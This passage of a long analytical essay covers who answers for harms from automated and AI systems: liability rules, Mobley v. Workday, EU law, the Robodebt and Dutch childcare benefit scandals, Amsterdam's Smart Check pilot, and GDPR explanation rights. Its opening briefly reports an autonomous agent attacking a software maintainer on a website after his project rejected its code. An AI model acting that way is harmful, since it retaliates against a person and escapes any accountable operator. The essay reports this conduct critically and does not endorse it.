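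Shambaugh had no named person to hold accountable, so the obvious remedy is a rule requiring one. Several open-source projects already have similar rules. Under the policy of LLVM, which makes tools for building software, the human contributor "is always the author and is fully accountable" and must be able to answer reviewers' questions personally. Matplotlib bans autonomous agents and reports offenders to GitHub, the site that hosts its code. SymPy, a mathematics library that received a submission from the same agent, had assumed that a person was behind every contribution. One member observed that in this case "no human will be held accountable for what it's doing". Manita proposed an amendment, but by May 2026 the project had closed it without adopting it.

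The incident also shows the limits of such policies. Matplotlib's rule kept the code out, but the agent then attacked Shambaugh on a website where the project had no authority. An effective rule would have to bind the companies that an operator depends on, such as the site hosting the agent's accounts and the company selling the operator access to a model. The rule could require each company to know who its customer is, and to pay for the harm itself if it cannot name them. European product law already works this way. If an injured person cannot find a manufacturer or importer in the EU, a shop that fails to name its supplier within a month may have to pay.

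Some operators would still avoid being traced by running a freely available model on their own hardware. Number plates don't make every driver traceable either, and in Britain motor insurers fund a body that compensates people injured by drivers who can't be traced. A similar system for agents would have drawbacks, since many people have good reasons to write software or blog posts anonymously, and a platform that checks identities can leak them. But it would have given Shambaugh someone to pursue. The operator might then have said that the agent was only supposed to write code, and a court would have faced the familiar question of whether to hold the operator liable for something unforeseen.

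### What the law provided in December 2026

California has barred one version of that defence. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule could matter in the state's own lawsuit against OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. Defendants can no longer use the computer as a scapegoat in this way, but they can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was partly at fault. The many-hands defence and Matthias's gap therefore remain.

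*Mobley v. Workday* is testing whether a vendor is liable along with its customers. Workday sells personnel software, including tools that help employers screen job applicants. Derek Mobley sued it in 2023, alleging that these tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday replied that the employers make the decisions. The court rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an "employment agency", since nothing indicated that it recruited candidates. But it accepted that Workday might be the employers' agent, because they had plausibly handed it the traditional work of rejecting and advancing applicants, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) attributes the decision partly to a wish to avoid liability loopholes. If the vendor were exempt and each employer could say it had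 merely followed the software's ranking, an applicant might have nobody to sue.

The case has since grown but has not reached a verdict. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let applicants aged 40 or over join a nationwide claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the bar is low at that stage. Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age law does not protect job applicants from practices that unintentionally disadvantage older people, HR Dive reports, but the claim survived. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Heather Bussing wrote that the court's order of March 6 changed little.

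Lin went further in a ruling on June 22. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she allowed claims under California law even for applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in employment history. Workday denies the allegations and says its tools look only at qualifications.

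Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes how Workday uses the problem of many hands as a legal argument in its latest filings, dated November 10, 2026. The company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Workday argues that a court would therefore have to examine each job separately, which would make a joint claim by more than 15,000 people impossible. It adds that there is no evidence that its AI scored most of those people.

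The applicants report the same rejections and silences from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not, so a rejection is weak evidence that the software was responsible. But applicants cannot see whether a system scored them, and the data that Workday handed over does not record age, so the plaintiffs' expert could not analyse it. Evidence is lacking partly because the applicants do not keep the records. The judge is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

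The European Union's new Product Liability Directive strengthens the law on defective products and counts software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that go on the market after that date. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but does not have to prove carelessness. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, as it may with an opaque AI system.

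Under the directive, manufacturers can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the member state has removed that defence, so a narrow version of the responsibility gap remains. The directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover discrimination, or lost income without an injury, although these are the usual harms of a system that ranks applicants or refuses loans. It also excludes free open-source software supplied outside a business, which may include OpenClaw itself.

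In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion AI Liability Directive, which would have helped with fault-based claims for some of the remaining harms. A court could have presumed that a company's breach of a duty of care led to the AI system's output, and could have ordered the company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People who suffer these harms must now rely on each country's rules about fault.

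The EU's AI Act instead imposes duties before any harm occurs. Since August 2, 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and tell companies that build on a model what it can and cannot do. This addresses the divided knowledge that Reed and colleagues describe. Heavier duties apply to high-risk systems, which include tools for credit scoring and recruitment. The provider must test the system, manage its risks, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its logs. These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026, but that year EU legislators agreed amendments that postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. A regulator can fine a company that breaches these duties. The person harmed does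 not receive the fine, but the logs could help that person bring a claim.

### One refusal and three companies

How much these rules would help the plumber depends on what she lost. Suppose three companies are now involved in the bank's loan software. A model developer supplies a language model that reads application forms, and warns in its documentation that the model tends to treat one month's income as typical. A software vendor builds the loan system on this model and never tests it on people with seasonal earnings. Three other tradespeople tell the bank that the system has misread their incomes, and the bank does nothing. The system then multiplies the plumber's January income by twelve, the bank refuses her, and she loses £7,000 of work. The table shows how each rule would apply to her if it covered her case.

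| Rule | Who would pay her £7,000? |
|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Perhaps the bank, which ignored complaints, or the vendor, which did not test. She must prove carelessness, and courts often refuse to compensate purely financial loss. |
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | Nobody, for a refusal. The bank would pay if its system had told her something false and she had reasonably relied on it. |
| The agent theory in Mobley v. Workday | The vendor as well as the bank, but only if the error amounted to unlawful discrimination. |
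| California's AB 316 | It creates no new claim, but none of the three could blame the system's autonomy. |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Nobody, because she lost only income. |
| EU AI Act | Nobody. From December 2027 a regulator could fine the vendor or the bank. |
| Strict liability for wrong automated decisions | Whichever company the legislature chose, most simply the bank. No such general rule exists. |

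She may well get no compensation, but the machine's autonomy has little to do with that. Courts have long been cautious about compensating lost business, so she would be in much the same position if a careless human underwriter had misread her income. The software can affect more people, because one untested rule can miscalculate the income of every seasonal earner who applies.

The result would be different if she had been hurt. Suppose the same three kinds of company were involved in supplying the software in a power tool, and a defect made the tool injure her hand. Under the new directive she could claim against the vendor as the manufacturer and, if the model itself was defective, against the developer as the maker of a component. Each would be liable for the whole loss, so she could collect all of it from one and leave the two to divide it between themselves. The company that lent her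 the tool would normally owe nothing under the directive, unless it had put its own brand on the tool or substantially modified it.

The bank might pay the plumber and then ask the vendor to reimburse it, but the licence may exclude the vendor's liability. A small bank that buys from a dominant supplier may have been unable to negotiate that term. Reed and colleagues propose that the regulated firm, here the bank, should remain primarily responsible, but regulators should also allocate responsibility to its suppliers according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

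### Dividing responsibility by replaying the records

One proposal would calculate those shares. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want AI agents to keep records detailed enough to show how each component affected the result. An investigator would first list which organisation built or maintains each component. The contribution κ of an organisation p to a harm is then:

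κ(p) = P(harm as things happened) − P(harm if p had acted properly)

An investigator might estimate the second probability by replaying the recorded run many times with p's component corrected. This is similar to asking "what if" questions of the self-driving cars, but here the answers are used to assess the organisations' conduct.

An organisation that contributed to a harm receives a share of responsibility only if a reasonably informed organisation in its position would have foreseen the harm. Because the standard is what it should have known, a company cannot avoid its share by keeping poor records or skipping tests. Each share is proportional to the organisation's contribution. The remainder goes to the "institutional layer", the bodies that could have closed the gap through standards, certification, monitoring or compensation schemes but did not.

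Suppose replays of the plumber's application lead to a wrongful refusal 90% of the time. The simplest reading of the method sets each share equal to the contribution:

| Organisation | Chance of refusal if it had acted properly | Contribution | Share of £7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | 70% | 0.20 | £1,400 |
| Software vendor | 40% | 0.50 | £3,500 |
| Bank | 75% | 0.15 | £1,050 |
| Institutions | – | 0.15 | £1,050 |

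If the developer could not have foreseen the problem, its £1,400 share would pass to the institutions, which would then bear £2,450. The method calculates how much of the loss falls within Matthias's gap and assigns that amount to a regulator or an industry body, but it does not fully close the gap. Unless such a body has a fund and a duty to pay, the plumber would bear that part herself.

The formula also gives strange results when causes overlap. Suppose the refusal required both the vendor's error and the bank's, so that correcting either would have prevented it. Each then has a contribution of 1, and the total is 2, so somebody has to scale the shares down. Now suppose either error was enough to cause the refusal. Correcting only one changes nothing, so each contribution is 0. Both companies were careless, yet neither owes anything, and the institutions owe the full amount. Hu and colleagues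 include a rule against evasion, but it applies only to companies whose contribution is above zero. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids both problems by averaging a party's contribution over every order in which the errors could be added. It would assign half to each company in both cases.

There is still little evidence that anyone can measure these contributions. Hu and colleagues built monitors that read an agent's log while the agent works and estimate the risk that the task will fail. On four sets of test tasks, the monitors did much better than chance and often gave warning early enough for someone to step in. In one set, which involved using websites, the warning signs included a badly aimed search, with an estimated failure risk of 51%, and an unexpected switch to an outside search engine, with a risk of 43%. Hu and colleagues attribute the first to whoever built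 the agent's search tool, for failing to set limits on it, and the second to the company running the platform, for failing to enforce limits on where the agent could go.

But a state that warns of failure may not cause it. An agent might turn to an outside search engine because it is already lost, in which case blocking the switch would not save the task. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that κ is a theoretical anchor that nobody observes directly. In their example, they name organisations that might be responsible but don't calculate each one's share of the responsibility. To get from "this state often precedes failure" to "this company should have prevented it", the researchers must judge what each company ought to have done, and a vendor's lawyers would contest that judgement.

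These records would be most useful after the plumber had been paid. She can't access or replay the vendor's logs, and a rule that made her prove each company's percentage would put the problem of many hands back on her. If the law instead let her recover the full £7,000 from the bank, the bank would have a strong reason to demand logs and test results from its suppliers before signing the next contract. The vendor and the developer could then dispute the 0.50 and 0.20 shares with the bank, which can afford an expert.

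## Who answered when governments automated welfare decisions?

The plumber has several companies to pursue, each of which can blame the others, but someone who depends on welfare usually has a single opponent, because the government makes the rules, runs the system and collects the money. Getting an answer still took years in two of the three best-documented cases, although having one opponent should make it easier. Australia's Robodebt scheme used a fixed formula and no training data. The Dutch tax office used a risk score learned from earlier childcare benefit applications. Amsterdam built a learned score for welfare applications, tested it for bias, consulted the people it would affect, and dropped it after a pilot.

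### How Robodebt produced false debts

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depends on that fortnight's earnings. From 2015 the Department of Human Services checked these reports against the tax office's annual figures. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that the system divided a person's annual earnings by 26 and treated the result as their earnings for every fortnight. If this average exceeded what the person had reported, the department invited them to prove their report was right. If they could not, it demanded repayment.

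Suppose a student receives benefits for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year and earns nothing. She then finds a job, leaves the benefit and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. The tax office correctly records A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Someone earning A$1,000 a fortnight would be due only A$50, so the system calculates that the department overpaid her by A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights she was on the benefit. She gets a bill for A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

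The formula works for someone who earns the same amount all year, but it fails for people who move in and out of work, as many people on benefits do. An expert who reported to the later Royal Commission wrote in The Conversation that students were especially likely to be affected, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. The plumber's bank made the reverse mistake when it multiplied her January income by twelve.

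The student could disprove the accusation with old payslips if she had kept them. But the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so a person who received a notice in 2016 might need records from six years earlier. By the end of 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers. Automation let the department accuse people with little effort, but disproving an accusation took as much work as ever.

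Mortgage Business reports that the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. It collected over A$750 million of this from 381,000 of them, according to The New Daily (2023). Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne, told reporters that the welfare agency took A$11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017, although she had agreed to a payment plan. She had just finished maternity leave and could not afford medical care for her daughter at the time (Canberra Daily, *Revealed*, 2026).

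The formula and the decision to use it were at fault. Better data would not have helped, because in the student's case both her reports and the tax record were accurate.

### What officials knew about Robodebt

Before the scheme began, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, obtained internal legal advice in 2014 that averaging might not comply with social security law. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem, and the committee approved it.

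People who appealed against their debts often won. Community Legal Centres Australia notes that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected averaging in many first-level decisions. But each ruling settled only one person's debt, and the department kept using averaging for everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that the government publish important first-level decisions and have a system for bringing them to senior officials' attention.

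The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who can investigate government departments, began examining the whole Robodebt scheme in January 2017. Officials eventually handed over the 2014 advice, but said that the proposal had since changed and no longer needed new legislation. The Royal Commission later found that this was false, and that officials had deliberately withheld the instructions on which the advice was based, which would have shown that it was false. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and it continued for more than two years. In Bovens's terms, the Ombudsman was a forum that asked questions and passed judgement, but it depended on the department for its evidence.

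The government stopped using income averaging in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that parts of it were unlawful and a case reached the Federal Court. In 2020 it settled a class action for A$1.2 billion. Most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, and only A$112 million was compensation, or less than A$300 per person on average. After the Royal Commission uncovered what officials had known, the victims' lawyers reopened the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

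The Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, including Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister. The anti-corruption body at first declined to investigate, saying it was unlikely to find significant new evidence (The New Daily's *Anti-corruption watchdog won’t pursue robodebt referrals* (2024)). It began an investigation in April 2025, under a deputy because the commissioner had a conflict of interest.

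In March 2026 the Robodebt corruption inquiry found that two of the six people it investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials of the other department while they were preparing the cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The inquiry cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the inquiry attributed Morrison's failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments.

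Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face charges. Investigators obtained key admissions, but a criminal court cannot hear them, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission judged that the remaining evidence would not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. An inquiry can therefore produce a fuller account of what happened but lead to a weaker sanction.

A separate inquiry in 2024 found that twelve current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct. The few who still worked in the public service received penalties such as reprimands, fines and demotions. Those who had left could not be penalised, which is why the Royal Commission had recommended allowing disciplinary declarations against former staff. The government made the only large payments, using taxpayers' money.

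### The Dutch childcare benefits score

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax office reclaims any excess later. In 2013 the office began using a model to pick out applications that might be wrong. Its director of benefits told investigators that the aim was to catch mistakes early and spare families large repayments.

The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) described the tax office's model for childcare benefit applications in its 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model then gave each application a risk score between 0 and 1, using dozens of indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare. Each month, the 100 highest-scoring applications went to caseworkers, who could hold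 up payment and ask for documents. The caseworkers could not see which indicators had produced a score, so they could not judge whether the suspicion was reasonable.

One indicator in the model was whether the applicant was Dutch. Nationality has some legal relevance, since foreign applicants qualify only if they live in the country lawfully, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence. Being foreign raised the risk score, although not enough to produce a high score on its own. The regulator ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

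The regulator found that the model did not penalise dual nationals, though accounts of the scandal often say it did, because it counted anyone with Dutch nationality as Dutch. However, the tax office kept records of second nationalities that it had no right to hold, and in May 2018 these covered more than 1.4 million people (NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020)). Its staff also used nationality in fraud investigations that did not involve the model. In two of these, they requested data on every applicant of a particular nationality.

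The tax office removed the nationality indicator in October 2018, nearly two years before the ruling, because retraining had shown that it no longer improved the predictions. The removal served the model's objective and was unrelated to discrimination. If nationality had still helped to predict errors, training would have given nobody a reason to remove it.

The model probably caused only part of the harm. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) says the tax office wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. At 100 applications a month, the model would have sent caseworkers 7,200 in that time, about a fifth of the number accused. It may have sent more, because the tax office also said that in principle it checked every application scoring above 0.8. Even so, many families must have come under suspicion in other ways,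 such as through investigations of the childcare businesses they used.

The tax office's way of reclaiming money ruined parents who had come under suspicion. A parent who could not prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs could lose the entire allowance, even if only a few hundred euros were in doubt. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted this approach until 2019. The head of the data protection authority later called the court's rulings against victims "of an unprecedented seriousness" (Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021)). Australians had won their appeals, although the formula stayed in place, whereas the Dutch court confirmed parents' debts on appeal.

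### Who exposed the Dutch scandal, and what followed

Two childcare businesses were among the first to alert the regulator. An agency in Eindhoven had noticed a tax official keeping records on parents with dual nationality. A daycare centre in Almere realised that half its parents had lost their benefit and that almost all of them had foreign backgrounds (Dutch News, 2019), a pattern that a single family could not have seen.

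The regulator received its first warning in April 2017. That July, the tax office told the regulator in writing that it held no data on dual nationality and did not use nationality to select people for checks. The tax office's director of benefits withdrew that statement in April 2019, and the regulator reported in July 2020. Missing records limited what the regulator could establish. The tax office had not documented the model's training before March 2016, and an employee, citing privacy law, had deleted the results of searches by nationality.

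The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely to face checks (NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022)). Households with incomes under €20,000 received 82.3% of the 1,000 highest risk scores, according to DutchReview's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud*.

The cabinet resigned in January 2021, though Mark Rutte returned as prime minister after the election two months later. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal case against the tax office. The regulator fined the tax office €2.75 million over the benefits data and the finance ministry €3.7 million over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters (Dutch News (2022)), and both fines moved money between parts of the state.

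The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it had wronged. Nearly 70,000 people applied, and by 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. Many had lost far more than €30,000, and their claims for the rest have taken much longer to settle. BTW Media cautions that the government's progress figures do not prove that every family has received full redress.

A second parliamentary inquiry reported in February 2024. It blamed all three branches of the state because politicians had demanded tougher enforcement, officials had treated weak signals as grounds for suspicion, and judges had upheld the results. It warned that the same thing could happen again (Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024)). A few months later, the data protection authority said that "very little has changed" in how public bodies used algorithms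 (Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024)).

### Amsterdam tests its system first

Amsterdam's officials knew this history when they began work on Smart Check in 2019. Caseworkers were choosing which welfare applications to send for investigation, and more than half of those investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted a model that would flag fewer people and be right more often. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and earlier benefits, but leaving out nationality, gender and age.

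The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports later analysed the system with the city's help. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
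| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against foreigners, and the last suggests bias against Dutch people. The city chose to equalise the second row because it wanted needless investigations to burden each group equally. It retrained the model, giving less weight to past cases in which people with non-Western nationalities had deserved investigation and more weight to cases in which they had not. It did the reverse for people with Western nationalities. In tests, the gap almost disappeared.

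The city also measured its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they automate. They too were biased, but against women and Dutch nationals.

The city consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member body of benefit recipients and their advocates. In March 2022 the council advised stopping the project, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that profiling everyone to find them was disproportionate. The developers removed some variables in response, including age, but the city went ahead. The council, like the people who commented on OpenAI's Model Spec, could only advise. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that a model could be fair to migrants and women separately and still be unfair to migrant women.

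The pilot ran in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than the old process, although it was meant to flag fewer, and Lighthouse found that the model's flags were hardly more likely to be right. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than foreigners.

The model flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers had been flagging only about 7% of people. Suppose those shares were exactly 50% and 7%. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. Among the training cases, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27. In the real population, the odds are 0.07/0.93 times that, or about 0.096, which is a probability of 9%. The city would therefore have investigated people who were very likely to have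 done nothing wrong. Lighthouse points out that the city could have raised the cut-off.

The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 120 of them and 98 of the men. That gap is 22%, but a gap at least this large would appear about one time in nine even if the model treated both groups alike. In its account on openresearch.amsterdam, the city calls the bias analysis inconclusive. It also says the model appeared to outperform the old method and produced fewer false alarms, which contradicts Lighthouse. Since the model had replaced the caseworkers' first screening during the pilot, nobody could compare the two on the same applications. Lighthouse has published its data and code, so outsiders can at least check its version.

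Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a system with such bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The prospect of having to justify the system had affected his decision before anyone asked him to. The project had cost about €535,000, and no official faced a sanction.

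Amsterdam then went back to its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. It promised a report on that bias but had postponed it several times by June 2025. A city that stops using a questionable model is still accountable for whatever replaces it, but applicants whom caseworkers wrongly flag have no pilot results to cite.

### How far the three cases can be compared

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Smart Check |
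|---|---|---|---|
| Where the main fault lay | Deployment: an invalid formula, used despite legal advice | Data and deployment: nationality as an indicator, and harsh recovery of money | Data and deployment: unrepresentative training cases and a low cut-off |
| First recorded warning | Internal legal advice, 2014 | Report to the regulator, April 2017 | Participation Council, March 2022 |
| Time until the disputed practice ended | About five years | 18 months for the nationality indicator | 20 months |
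| What ended it | The Solicitor-General's advice and a court case | Retraining | An elected official's decision |

The objective mattered in each case, although it does not appear in the first row. All three systems looked for money that people should not have received, and none looked for people who had received too little. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find residents who were entitled to welfare but had not applied for it. Such a system would also make mistakes, but a person it wrongly flagged would get an unnecessary letter instead of a debt.

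In all three cases, the people who first warned about the system had no power to stop it. The lawyers could advise, the childcare businesses could report what they saw, and the Participation Council could object. Amsterdam acted faster than Australia once it had evidence, but three cases are too few to show why. It may have acted faster because it had tested for bias. But its system was also far smaller and brought in no money that the city would have to repay, and its politicians remembered the scandal that had brought down a government.

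These cases also cannot show how often automated welfare systems go wrong. Failures make news, while systems that work, or that do harm nobody has noticed, get little attention. Chance also affects what outsiders learn. Feathers (2023), *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, recounts that reporters investigating a welfare algorithm in Rotterdam received key information because officials sent it by accident. Amsterdam released its files at once, but the city was then confident that its system was fair, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

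A few cases can still disprove a general claim. Robodebt's formula was simple enough for anyone to understand, but that did not make it safer, because the people who understood it best concealed how it worked. Human caseworkers received the cases that the Dutch model flagged, but this did not protect the families. Smart Check passed bias tests at first but failed them once it was in use.

All three systems also belonged to public bodies, which, unlike the plumber's bank, have to answer to parliaments and councils and respond to public records requests. If the bank's scoring system had the same faults as Smart Check, no councillor could question the manager who bought it, and no reporter could request the code under public records law. The plumber would have to rely on whatever rights the law gives her as the person refused.

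## Do rights to reasons, appeal and human review work?

On paper, the plumber has strong rights. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018, and Britain kept a version after leaving. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

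A company can still automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

To use these rights, she has to know which company made the decision and roughly how. Two credit-scoring companies were in court for years over those questions.

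### When a score counts as a decision

A lender in Germany refused a loan to a woman named in court papers as OQ, after receiving unfavourable information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had scored her. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. In 2020 the regional data protection authority sided with SCHUFA, and she went to court.

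The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU 2023) ruled that calculating a score is itself a decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. A computer alone had produced the score, so the decision was solely automated even though another company acted on the score.

The judges wanted to close a gap like the one the plumber faced. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would owe no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give one because it generally does not have the information. They also called Article 22 "a prohibition in principle", which means a company can break it even if nobody complains.

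As Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, the ruling rests on a finding of fact about how lenders use the scores. Suppose 1,000 people with poor scores apply to a bank. If the bank refuses 980 of them, the score determined the outcome. If loan officers study each file and refuse 600, the agency can argue that the score did not determine the outcome. An applicant sees only her own refusal, so she cannot tell how much the bank relied on her score.

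The test also weakens an applicant's claim to an explanation under Article 22 as the bank's staff contribute more to the decision. That is reasonable if the staff really reconsider each case, but it gives companies a reason to employ reviewers who change nothing and to describe their work as a human decision.

### What the company has to explain

In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had treated her as unable to afford it. But the score that Dun & Bradstreet disclosed to her suggested that her credit was very good. It also told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting".

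An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company had not explained itself adequately. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, declined to, although the company had told CK nothing more. She sued again. The new court appointed an expert, who said that CK needed the data used, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert said the company should also list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

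In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The company must explain this in a form that an ordinary person can follow. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result could be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not. If the score the company disclosed differs from the one that led to a refusal, it must also explain the difference.

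Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The judges ruled that the company must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs secrecy against the person's rights and decides how much she may see. They found that an Austrian law that generally put trade secrets first was incompatible with this procedure.

The word "actually" may matter most, because CK's first explanation was apparently false. A customer can rarely discover that alone, and the ruling does not guarantee her the means to verify everything. But a court that sees the formula can compare it with what the company told her. The drawback is delay. CK's case concerned a phone contract, and more than five years passed between CK's first victory and the ruling, which sent the case back to Vienna for another decision.

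### One refusal, explained

An explanation that met this standard could fit on one page. Suppose the scoring system gives the plumber points and converts them into a probability of repaying with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−points/100)). The bank's cut-off of about 0.83 then equals 161 points, and her score of 0.80 equals 139.

| Factor | What the bank recorded | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | Employee earning £30,000 | 220 |
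| Income | £18,000 (January's £1,500 × 12) | −60 |
| Employment | Self-employed | −40 |
| Repayment history | No missed payments | +19 |
| Total | | 139 |

She is 22 points short. The system adds or subtracts 5 points for every £1,000 of income, so an extra £4,400 would have got her the loan. The bank could write: "We recorded your income as £18,000, which is your January income multiplied by twelve. If it had been £22,400 or more, we would have approved your application." This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the facts that would have reversed the result.

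Her tax return shows £31,000. With that figure, she would have 204 points and a probability of 0.88, and she would get a loan. The sentence about January makes the explanation useful, because without it she might think the bank was telling her to earn another £4,400.

The company also has to choose which change to report. If she were an employee, she would score 179 and pass, so "you would have been approved if you had been employed" is equally true. Methods that look for the smallest change need a way to compare a sum of money with a change in employment status. One option is to divide the change in income by the typical variation in applicants' incomes, and to count a change in employment status as 1. If the typical variation is £10,000, the extra £4,400 counts as 0.44 and the company reports the change in income. If the company uses £3,000 instead, the extra £4,400 counts as 1.47, and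 the company tells the self-employed plumber that she would have been approved as an employee.

She can't tell from either version whether 161 is a fair cut-off, or whether being self-employed should lower a score by 40 points. To argue about that, she needs the factors and their weights as well as the smallest change.

### Newer rights in the EU and Britain

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even when a decision is not fully automated. It covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" the output of certain high-risk systems, such as credit-scoring tools, so a loan applicant would keep the right even if a loan officer signed the decision. The deployer must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article contains no right of appeal or human review, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the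 same right.

The status of Article 86 in December 2026 is unclear. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the duties on high-risk systems, does not mention it. But the regulation also postponed until December 2027 the rules that determine whether credit and hiring tools are high-risk. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until then, and an applicant could reply that legislators did not postpone her right to an explanation.

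Even after that date, the same regulation exempts the operators of high-risk systems already on the market unless the design later changes significantly. If the plumber's bank keeps its present software much as it is, Article 86 may never help her. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

Britain, by contrast, has loosened its limits on automated decisions while keeping most of the safeguards. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law in February 2026. Companies can now make significant decisions automatically on most lawful grounds, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The act treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", a phrase meant to exclude reviewers who only click a button.

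| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can demand | Status in December 2026 |
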